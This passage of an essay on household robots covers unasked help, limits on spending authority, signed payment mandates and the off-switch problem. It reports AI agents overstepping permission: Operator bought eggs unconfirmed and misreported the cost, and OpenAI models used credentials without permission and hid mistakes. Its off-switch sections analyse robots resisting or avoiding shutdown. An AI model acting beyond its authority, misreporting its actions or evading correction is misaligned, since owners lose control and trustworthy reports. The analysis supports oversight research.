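| ChatGPT, on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant, on request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant, offers unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant, acts unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unasked help from AI was more threatening than help on request, but the effect was small, at about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. More surprisingly, offering to help was no less threatening than helping without asking. If this holds at home, a robot that offers help can threaten its owners as well as interrupt them, because the offer can imply that they aren't coping. It may not hold for most chores. Harari and Amir suggest that someone might welcome unasked help with cooking but not with writing, if writing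 matters more to their sense of who they are.

How often a robot offers help also matters. In *Need Help?* (2024), a study of programmers, proactive coding assistants raised the number of completed tasks by 12–18%. Between 80% and 90% of participants preferred them to an ordinary chat assistant, but only half did when the suggestions came more often. A suggestion on a screen is easier to ignore than a robot in the kitchen, so frequent offers may be even less welcome at home.

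Research on home devices is closer to the subject but gives fewer firm numbers. Meurisch, Mihale-Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems*, collected 3,168 responses from 272 people during their daily lives. The responses showed what people expected from a proactive assistant, not how they felt after living with one, and these expectations depended on the person and the situation. Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, kept a wheeled robot in a home for two months, but their survey respondents had only watched a video of it that ran under three minutes.

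*Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) reports people's views on robotic furniture meant to help older people stay in their own homes. Participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unasked help when their hands were full and with routine tasks such as taking medication, but otherwise preferred to ask for help themselves. These preferences seem a sensible starting point for a humanoid, which can also startle or bump into someone.

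None of these experiments followed people living with a humanoid for months, and opinions can change a lot in that time. A study of the Nest that ended in February 2012 would have recorded the man with the pregnant daughter as satisfied and missed his later change of opinion. Other people may grow to like a robot that unsettled them in the first week.

### Relief from work, or loss of control

The strongest argument for more initiative is that an owner who has to give every order still does much of the work. The sociologist Allison Daminger, in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), found that noticing what a household needs and planning how to provide it are also labour. Someone has to realise on Sunday that the children will run out of clean sports kit by Tuesday, and a robot that washes clothes only on command leaves that to the owner.

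Patel and Chernova cite Daminger's work to argue that having to give a robot tasks can burden its owner. They also cite research on families with nannies and au pairs, in which the ideal helper sees what needs doing and does it without being asked. That research is good evidence that people value initiative in human helpers, but weaker evidence about robots, which make different mistakes and may not understand a family as an experienced nanny does.

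A robot that notices what needs doing may also create work, as some systems did in Patel and Chernova's simulations, because someone has to check what it has done and undo its mistakes. Kraus and colleagues measured mental effort directly and found no significant difference between their four versions of NAO. However, their groups were so small that they could have missed a moderate effect, and planning a nesting box is a poor test of whether a robot can relieve someone of keeping track of a whole household.

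One argument against more initiative is that people lose skills they no longer use. An owner who hasn't planned a meal for three years may struggle to do so when the robot breaks down. The experiments above don't test this. Harari and Amir measured whether people felt less competent, not whether they lost skills. They also cite a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues, in which proactive AI support could lower people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI seemed very knowledgeable. Losing a skill isn't always bad, since few people miss washing sheets by hand. It matters more if the owner enjoys the skill or would need it without the robot.

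The threat to privacy is harder to avoid, because a robot can't anticipate a routine without observing it. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a research review, links bad experiences more to frustration, interruption and the feeling of being monitored than to inaccuracy. An owner can feel monitored even if the data never leaves the house, though it also matters who else sees it.

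The evidence is more direct on whether help can weaken an owner's sense of running her own home. People trusted the NAO robot less when it decided for them, wanted to choose when a robot arm helped, and asked for robotic furniture to check with them before moving. Yet many of the same people liked having a proactive helper. These findings are compatible if the decision people want to keep is which jobs to hand over. Someone who employs a housekeeper still runs her home without approving every load of washing, but she would feel differently if the housekeeper began answering her letters unasked.

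The aged-care review reports that people accept robots more readily when their initiative has limits and they can opt out at any time. Harari and Amir recommend increasing initiative gradually, so people have time to get used to it. A household robot could do both by acting only on request at first and asking, once for each kind of job, whether the owner would like it to take over. She might hand over the laundry completely, tend the tomatoes herself, and have the robot tell her when the bread is running low but leave the shopping to her.

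## Authority to spend money and run errands

Even if a robot is 99% sure that its owner would like more coffee by Friday, that confidence does not give it the right to use her card.

Courts have long dealt with the human version of this problem, in which one person buys and sells for another. Agency law covers cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under her control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises this law in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which American judges often consult. According to the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, based on the principal's "manifestations" (things she has said or done that show what she wants), that she wishes him to act as he does.

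Section 2.02 of the Restatement defines the scope of this authority, and the law-school text *Agency* (Open Casebook, 2025) reproduces it with examples. The agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, plus whatever is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives as he reasonably understands them. A driver she sends across the country with a package may buy petrol on her behalf even if she never mentioned it, but he may not sell a house. An agent she asks to buy rare books may sign the contract for them. If the seller has added a clause sending her unrelated legal claims to arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept that clause.

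What the robot has learned about its owner matters under this rule. If an agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean. So if the owner says "sort out dinner", and the robot knows that she always means an order from the Thai restaurant on the corner, it has authority to place that order. It has no such authority if she has given no instruction and it only predicts that she is in the mood for Thai food.

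An owner's conduct is harder to interpret than her words. If the robot has bought coffee unasked three times and she drank it each time without complaint, she may be content with the arrangement, or she may not have noticed it. A robot that treats silence as permission could widen its own authority by overstepping and waiting to see whether anyone objects, much as Alexa could turn one answer about a kitchen light into a nightly habit. It seems safer to require an explicit yes before a robot spends money in a new way.

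Agency law doesn't apply directly to robots. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on the subject explains that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. Section 2.02 is still a good standard for a robot to use in deciding what its instructions permit. But a robot can't owe anyone damages, so if it exceeds those instructions, the owner, the maker, the shop or a bank has to bear the loss.

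### What shopping software has done

No humanoid robot on sale for the home appears able to pay for things by itself. Jang and colleagues mention no payments among NEO's functions. Robots could gain this ability quickly, since one with an internet connection could use the same shopping software as a laptop. So far, the evidence on how such purchases go wrong comes from software agents.

The best-known case involves Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler gave Operator the logins it needed for grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 at one shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on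 to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he saw on his phone that Operator had bought a dozen eggs.

The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it bought the eggs without doing so. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It promised to make the confirmation requirements stricter and to improve how the model detects ambiguous situations in which it should ask.

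Under section 2.02, Operator clearly had no authority to make the purchase. A reasonable assistant asked to "find" something wouldn't buy it, and access to Fowler's logins did not amount to permission to pay. The safeguard apparently relied on the model to identify when it should check with the user, so a model that misread its instructions could also skip the check meant to catch the misreading.

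One purchase by an early preview product doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT similar abilities. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT asks permission before making a purchase and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Newer models are much more capable, so confusion between "find" and "buy" should be rarer.

More capable models have still exceeded their permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model the company had trained for long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring of whole runs rather than single steps, and then restored limited access. In September the company also set up a formal process for investigating and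 publishing such behaviour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). A model that uses a password just because it has access to it makes the same mistake Operator made with the saved cards.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the model would go ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. At times it used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Milwaukee Sun). It was also less honest than its predecessor about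 what it had and hadn't done.

Yet GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. A model can therefore get better at a job while getting worse at staying within its instructions. These are one company's internal tests, without published error rates, and none of the reports describes a household purchase. Still, the tests suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on a shopping robot's own account of what it is about to buy or has bought.

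### A permission that the owner signs

One way to avoid that reliance is to record the owner's permission in a form that the shop and the bank can check themselves. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, a set of rules for payments by software agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of the protocol's principles. Under this principle, a payment should rest on proof of what the user agreed to, because a language model's interpretation of her wishes may be wrong.

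The proof consists of mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. Her device signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. If someone changed "$80" to "$800" after she signed, the check would fail.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much it may spend and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each starts "open", as a set of conditions, and becomes "closed" once it refers to one particular purchase. A purchase in the owner's absence works roughly like this:

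1. The agent repeats back to the owner what it thinks she wants it to buy.
2. She approves this on a "trusted surface", a screen that is not under the agent's control, and confirms who she is with a fingerprint, for example.
3. Her device signs the open mandates, which contain her conditions, such as a budget.
4. The agent looks for an offer that meets them. The shop assembles a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to supplying the goods.
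5. The agent closes the mandates, tying them to that cart and that exact amount.
6. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, checks that the agent may use the card. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the cart.
7. The shop and the payment companies issue receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

If the shop is unsure what the owner wants, it can require her to come back and confirm. Her bank can also require its own check, as banks already do for some online payments. When she is available at the time of purchase, she approves the finished cart, and the mandate lists the exact goods.

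The trusted surface matters most for a household robot. If the robot reads out a total and its owner says yes, her approval is reliable only if the total is correct. Fowler might have agreed to $19.68 and would still have paid $31.43. The owner's phone would instead show her the cart that the shop had signed.

A mandate proves what the owner signed, but not that she read it. It works only for conditions that software can check, such as a budget of $80, and not for requests like "nice apples, not too soft." It also protects only payments that go through the protocol. An agent that can open a browser and use a saved card, as Operator did, can pay without a mandate, so an owner who adopts this system should also remove the saved cards.

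AP2 is still at an early stage. Its documentation describes version 0.2, which handles cards first, with real-time bank transfers to come. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, announced work on agent payments that draws on AP2 and on a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent. Its payments group is still developing the specifications, according to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. *AP2*, a guide from the website-testing company Lumar, described adoption in July 2026 as early pilots, with the named adopters still running trials. Banks have also begun to experiment with agent payments. *Agentic AI Use May Trigger Existing Consumer Finance Laws* (Dhaliwal, Gatto and Shah, 2026) reports that in March Banco Santander announced the first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework.

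### A week of groceries

A mandate for a household robot could look like this. The owner lets the robot order the groceries on her list from two named supermarkets. It may spend up to $80 a week, including delivery, fees and tips. If something is out of stock, it may buy another brand of the same product in the same size, for up to 20% more, except for items she has marked "exact". The permission ends after four weeks. Before each order, the robot checks:

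allowed = listed shop AND (listed item or permitted substitute) AND (spent this week + full price ≤ $80) AND not expired

A purchase must meet every condition in this check, however sure the robot is that the owner would be pleased. Unlike the rule for acting, asking or waiting, the check doesn't use probabilities. The robot can still use what it has learned about the owner, for instance to choose which evening to order, but only for purchases that pass.

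| What happens | What the owner probably wants | Does the mandate cover it? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her $2.50 oat milk is out of stock, and another brand is $2.90 | The other brand | Yes, it is the same product for 16% more | Buys it and tells her |
| Only almond milk is left, at $2.40 | Hard to say | No, it is a different product | Leaves it out and tells her |
| A third shop has her usual oat milk | Her usual oat milk | No, the shop isn't on the list | Asks whether to add the shop |
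| The usual $74 basket now comes to $83 | The whole basket | No, it exceeds the cap | Tries the other listed shop, then asks |
| A $62 water bill looks overdue | To have it paid, if it is real | No, it isn't groceries | Shows her the bill |

The price rise shows why the wording of the mandate matters. If the cap had been $80 per order instead of per week, the robot could have split the basket into two orders of about $42 without exceeding it. A cap on the goods alone would have missed most of the problem with Fowler's eggs, where the fees and tip came to more than the eggs did. The robot could get below $80 by leaving something out, but the mandate doesn't specify what to drop first. Unless the owner has ranked the items, the robot should ask her.

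The water bill is the clearest case of wanting without authorising. Suppose the owner is on a long flight, the deadline is midnight, and late payment adds a $10 charge. The robot is 90% sure that the bill is real and unpaid. If it is wrong, perhaps because the letter is a scam, she loses $62. Paying is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 62 = 2.8

compared with 0 for waiting, so a robot that only calculated expected values would pay. But paying a water company isn't necessary or incidental to buying groceries, and it makes no difference that $62 would fit within the weekly cap. The robot should leave the bill unpaid, even though on these numbers the decision makes her slightly worse off on average.

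Respecting limits has that drawback, but the owner can reduce it in advance. She could sign a second mandate that lets the robot pay household bills only if she has paid the company before, the account number hasn't changed and the amount is close to the usual one. A scam letter would probably fail the account number check. Without such a mandate, even if the robot paid one bill correctly, she would be unsure what else it might pay.

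### Who bears the loss

If the robot misreads "4 bags of coffee" as 40 and spends $400 from its owner's account, she may have to deal with her bank, the shop and the company behind the robot, and different rules apply to each.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The definition has an exception for people to whom the consumer has given access, so it may not cover the 40 bags. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm briefing, the law presumes that a consumer who hands over her credentials so that an agent can make payments has authorised the transfers, even if the agent goes beyond what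 she intended. The regulation's official commentary applies the same rule to a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed.

A robot's purchase can exceed its authority under agency law and still count as authorised when its owner asks her bank for the money back. This rule made sense for people, because a bank can't know what a customer told her nephew when she lent him her card, and she chose the nephew. The owner also chose the robot, but she is much less able to judge its reliability than a relative's.

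The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, treat a transfer as unauthorised if someone makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by fraud. An owner therefore has more protection against a thief who steals the robot's password than against the robot's mistakes. It is less clear what would happen if hidden text on a shop's website tricked the robot into placing an order, since nobody would have stolen anything and the robot would have used access that its owner gave it.

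Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had "implied or apparent authority", and Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, notes that nobody has tested this for AI agents. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that a principal is bound if something she said or did led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent was acting for her. An owner who saved her card in the robot's shopping account may have done enough to be bound. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed, but that doesn't help someone who receives exactly what her robot ordered.

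That leaves the company that supplies the robot or its shopping software. Goodwin regards disputes between users and these companies as the main legal risk, because the law on disputes with banks is largely settled. The outcome will depend largely on the terms of service and the evidence. A signed mandate for four bags would show that the order for 40 was the software's error, but an owner who had only spoken to the robot might have to rely on the company's logs. AP2 provides signed mandates but leaves payment networks to decide who pays.

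Regulators have not yet adapted these rules to AI agents. In November 2026, Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on AI agents under either regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association's January white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), examines gaps in both, but the association stresses in its press release that the paper doesn't call for immediate new regulation. The association's members are banks, which could face more claims if regulators decided to protect consumers from their agents' mistakes.

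British and European customers have somewhat stronger protection. Banks must normally refund payments that customers didn't consent to, apart from the first £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, though customers can lose more if they were grossly negligent with their security details. It is still unclear whether signing up for a robot counts as consent to everything it buys. Chargeflow lists a UK Treasury consultation on agent payments, and notes that shopping agents are not among the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Shoppers in both places can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, so they could return an unwanted jumper, but not food that spoils quickly.

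### Errands without a payment

Some errands that cost nothing are harder to undo than a purchase. 1X advertises that NEO will open the door for guests from its first day. If the robot lets in the wrong person, closing the door afterward doesn't help. A shop, a card company and a bank can each stop a bad payment, but the robot may be the only check on who comes in.

An instruction such as "let the plumber in at ten" also leaves a lot out. Section 2.02 would let the robot show the plumber to the leaking tap, since that is incidental to the repair. It probably wouldn't cover a second man who says he is the plumber's colleague, or a return visit on Friday. The owner could write a mandate for this too, allowing the robot to open the door once, between ten and eleven, to someone who gives the code from the booking, and requiring it to call her if anyone else arrives. Nothing like a spending cap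 limits what a stranger can do once inside, so the mandate has to be strict about who comes in and when.

Handing over a parcel raises a similar problem. Suppose a man in a courier's jacket says he delivered a box to the wrong address and needs it back. His story is plausible and may be true, but if he is lying and the robot gives him the box, the owner loses it. The robot can usually keep the box until the owner has checked his story, because a genuine courier can come back. The choice is harder if the owner has arranged for someone to collect a return that afternoon, but then the robot should have a name or collection number to compare.

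Opening a box can have legal effects. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) summarises a case about roofers who ordered, opened and installed packs of shingles for homeowners. The court held that the homeowners had accepted the contract terms on the packaging through the roofers. Someone can therefore agree to terms she has never seen by having another person unpack for her. The roofers were people, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a robot opens the box.

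Collecting medicine combines several of these difficulties. The pharmacy has to decide whether to give a prescription to a robot, and the robot would learn something private from the label. Mistakes are hard to reverse because pharmacies generally can't resell medicine that a customer has taken away. The substitution rule for oat milk would be dangerous here, so if the pharmacist proposes a different drug or dose, the robot should put the pharmacist in touch with the owner instead of agreeing to the change itself.

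Permission to pick up pills also doesn't give a robot authority to sign a form on the counter. Open Casebook's text describes a case in which a lawyer who handled someone's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in that person's hospital admission papers. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it, and the robot's claim to such authority is weaker than the lawyer's.

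### Standing permission or a yes each time

The owner could approve every act herself instead of giving the robot mandates. She would catch some mistakes, but approving everything would take a lot of her attention. Fowler found Operator's constant pauses to ask for information one of its biggest limitations. Futurism also complained that Operator's need for guidance and permission took away much of the point of having an agent.

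The number of questions the owner must answer depends on what she has to approve. If the robot asks about each of 25 items in a weekly order, she answers 1,300 questions a year. If she approves the finished basket, she answers 52. If she gives the robot a mandate that she renews every four weeks, she answers 13, plus a few about shortages and price rises. With 1,300 questions, approval fatigue would probably lead her to approve items with little thought.

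A standing mandate has the opposite weakness, because no one looks at the individual purchase. But it does limit the damage:

largest loss = weekly cap × weeks until she notices or the mandate expires

With a weekly cap of $80 and a four-week term, the most the owner can lose is $320, even if every purchase is useless. If she checks the receipt each week, the most she can lose is about $80. Approving each purchase individually sets no such limit, since she could carelessly approve one of any size.

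Mandates also go out of date. An owner who signed one for her usual groceries may be away next week or have guests with allergies. The Restatement allows for such changes by judging an agent's authority when he decides how to act, taking account of what he knows by then. If the robot has heard her book a holiday, it should ask before ordering a week's fresh food, even if every item is on the list.

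The owner should probably start by approving each grocery basket before the robot pays for it. This takes her a minute a week, and the receipts and her corrections show how well the robot chooses. If she rarely changes anything after a couple of months, she loses little by signing a standing mandate that lets it buy groceries without asking. It makes sense for her to keep approving each purchase from a new shop, payment to a new person, visit from a stranger and anything involving medicine, because these are rare enough for her to read each request properly and a mistake could do much more harm.

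The owner also has to be able to withdraw a standing permission. Under agency law, she only has to tell the agent. Under Regulation E, though, she remains responsible for payments made with credentials she handed over until her bank knows she has withdrawn permission. If she says "stop buying things" in the kitchen and the robot orders again that night, the bank may still treat the order as hers. Makers could prevent this by having the robot's app cancel the payment credential as soon as she says stop.

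## Letting the owner stop the robot

An owner who says "stop buying things" is using a veto, her power to stop or undo something the robot has proposed or begun. Accepting a veto is different from obeying an order, which means doing a task because she said to. Suppose the robot decides to prune the roses and its owner tells it to leave them alone. A robot that accepts vetoes stops pruning. It may then decide to sweep the path, and stop that too if she objects. It could accept every veto and still choose all its own tasks.

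A veto takes little of the owner's attention, since she has to speak only when she objects. But it works only if the robot lets her stop it, and a robot can have a reason not to, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If engineers build a robot to get the roses pruned by evening, it fails at that goal if the owner stops it. A plan that avoids her, such as pruning while she is out, therefore scores higher than one that gives her a chance to object.

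### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would do better, by its own estimates, to leave its off switch working. Their robot is considering a single action. It can act without giving the owner a chance to stop it, announce the action and let her decide, or switch itself off. Let U be the value of the action to her, with 0 meaning that nothing happens. The basic argument has five premises:

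1. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the owner.
2. It doesn't know U, but it has a probability for each value U might take.
3. The owner knows U, even though she can't write down all her preferences for the robot.
4. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative.
5. Letting her decide costs nothing.

If the robot decides alone, acting is worth the average value, E[U], and switching itself off is worth 0. The best it can do is therefore max(E[U], 0). If it lets the owner decide, it gets U whenever U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The main result is that

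E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This is true because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either. If the action might be good or bad, letting her decide is strictly better. Her decision gives the robot information about what she wants, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it.

For the jar of greyish paste in the fridge, throwing it out unasked was worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Letting an owner who never makes mistakes decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever choice is right, letting her decide is worth

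0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below about 0.46, so her judgement needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. The requirement becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident:

| Probability that she wants the jar thrown out | Value of acting | Value of letting her decide | Letting her decide is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
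| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.002 |

When the robot is 99% confident, letting its owner decide helps only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in fifty, and few people are that reliable when shouting from another room.

A fixed error rate is a little unfair to owners, who probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with the noisily rational model. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of letting the owner decide is

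Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The amount subtracted is what the robot would lose if she intervened at random.

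Under this formula, a robot should sometimes withhold its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. That seems right for toddlers, but the robot would apply the same reasoning to any adult whose judgement it considered too poor, and it could be mistaken.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful. A robot that never learned what its owner liked would always have a reason to let her decide, but it would rarely propose anything she wanted.

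### When the robot becomes confident

A robot has less reason to let its owner stop it as it learns more about her. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this "the problem of fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game.

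According to this argument, a robot that lets its owner stop it only to learn what she wants could learn the same thing by watching her or asking her questions. Once it has learned all it expects to, being stopped gives it no new information, so it has no reason to allow it. It can also foresee this, so it has a reason to resist now, keep learning, and act later on what it has learned. She loses little if its final picture of what she wants is right, but if that picture is wrong in a way that more evidence wouldn't fix, she can no longer correct it.

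Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the owner's decision being the robot's only source of information about U. Otherwise, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs from another source, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture" for this reason.

Russell replied that a robot should never become certain of something false. If it starts by giving every possible set of preferences some probability, evidence will move it towards the truth, and while any doubt remains it will let the human decide. He added that a slightly wrong model would do little harm, since a robot whose model was off by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops looking for evidence when more of it isn't worth gathering, which can happen long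 before it is certain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people can now write down would have settled on something far from what they want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is mostly about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

A household robot clearly could become confident and wrong on a small scale. The robot that underestimated its owner's weakness of will became about 96% sure that she wanted her book left on the sofa, when she wanted it shelved. Russell's reply holds only if the robot considers the true explanation, and this one didn't. Suppose the robot now carries the book back to the sofa whenever someone shelves it, and she tells it to stop. If a right move gains as much as a wrong one loses, the robot does better to accept the stop only if she errs less than 4% of the time. But its model assumes that an owner who wants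 the book on the sofa will still shelve it one evening in five, so it would treat her order to stop as another slip.

A programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's software turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it calculates that its value is at least 2. Its choice loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average of 2.5 per game, and no instructions from the human can make the game worth playing.

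An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot values being off at 0, so it carries on. Carey also considers a robot hard-coded to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. The game is worth 1 when the software is right and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

### When the robot knows more

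The third premise of the off-switch game, that the owner knows what the action is worth, is often false. A robot in the kitchen can see that the milk is about to boil over when its owner upstairs can't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the robot and the owner each know something the other doesn't.

In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

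| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always lets her decide, she refuses on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on the new one, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant does better if it runs code written for the old system without asking and lets her decide only about code written for the new one. This policy averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals, the best policy sometimes requires the assistant to act without asking her.

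Better communication can solve this. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, she can make every decision without any loss. A robot that says "The milk is boiling over" before its owner decides does this on a small scale. But partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a version with three operating systems, giving the user more detail about her own computer made the best assistant leave fewer decisions to her. These results describe ideal strategies for a single decision, so they are more useful for identifying what a designer should watch for than for predicting how a particular robot will behave.

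*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for checking. In one of its cases, the robot does worse if it asks about every proposal than if it asks only about the doubtful ones, because the human can't tell which proposals are doubtful and rejects good ones along with bad ones.

### A commitment that doesn't depend on confidence

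Another approach is to have the robot let its owner stop it, whatever it estimates U to be. Carey points out that the designers then only need the part that handles stops to work correctly, even if some of the robot's beliefs about what people want are wrong.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which guides the training of its Claude models, takes this approach to software. Anthropic writes that training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing. If so, the model's confidence is poor evidence that it should continue. Claude may object to an instruction, or decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent. But if someone with the proper authority tries to stop or pause it, it should not resist by lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic also doesn't want this commitment to depend on whether Claude accepts the reasons for it.

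The company's argument compares four cases. Accepting correction loses little if a model has good values, and it lets people prevent a disaster if the model has bad ones. A model that resists correction may do no harm if its values are good, but its makers will have been lucky. If its values are bad, the result could be catastrophic.

Suppose that, in the jar example, the owner errs 10% of the time and the robot is 99% sure that she wants the jar thrown out. If 99% is accurate, acting is worth 9.7 and letting her decide is worth 8.89, so committing to let her decide loses 0.81. If the robot is overconfident and the true figure is 70%, acting is worth 1 and letting her decide is worth 5.7, so the commitment gains 4.7. The commitment is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the robot is this overconfident is more than about 15%. If the jar might hold the irreplaceable sourdough starter, so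 that a mistake loses 200, letting her decide is better even when the 99% is accurate. The designer has to make this calculation in advance, because an accurate robot and an overconfident one would both report 99%.

The drawback is that the robot also obeys mistaken commands to stop. Suppose the owner sees the robot reaching over the hob and shouts "Stop!", not realising that it is about to turn off the gas under an empty pan. A robot with a fixed commitment to stopping will stop, leaving the gas on. It can explain why it was reaching, and she can then turn off the gas or tell it to continue, but if she has already left the room, the pan burns. Anthropic accepts this kind of drawback, and says it may end up imposing restrictions that it would regret if it could verify that a model was trustworthy.

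Anthropic also does not ask for complete submission, because then everything would depend on the people in control having good intentions. It mainly has its own oversight in mind, and its official decisions prevail over those of users in a conflict about safety. A robot maker that copied this arrangement would secure its own power to correct the robot, but the owner would need a separate commitment from the maker that she could stop it.

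A rule that covers only what the robot does after a stop command doesn't prevent it from avoiding the command. In another of Carey's games, a robot hard-coded to shut down on command avoids situations in which the human can give the command. A household robot might likewise prune the roses while everyone is out so that no one can stop it. Rewarding the robot for being stopped doesn't fix this, because a large reward will make it shut down even when it is working properly. The commitment must therefore also rule out avoiding, delaying or discouraging a stop.

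Recent work tries to build in such commitments more formally. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals above the robot's task and extends the off-switch game to many steps. It adds constraints to stop an AI system from gradually weakening human control or creating another system that lacks the commitment. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), deference comes from rewards the system learns in training rather than from uncertainty about what people want. This removes the problem of growing confidence, but the owner depends on the training having worked.

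### Stopping a body

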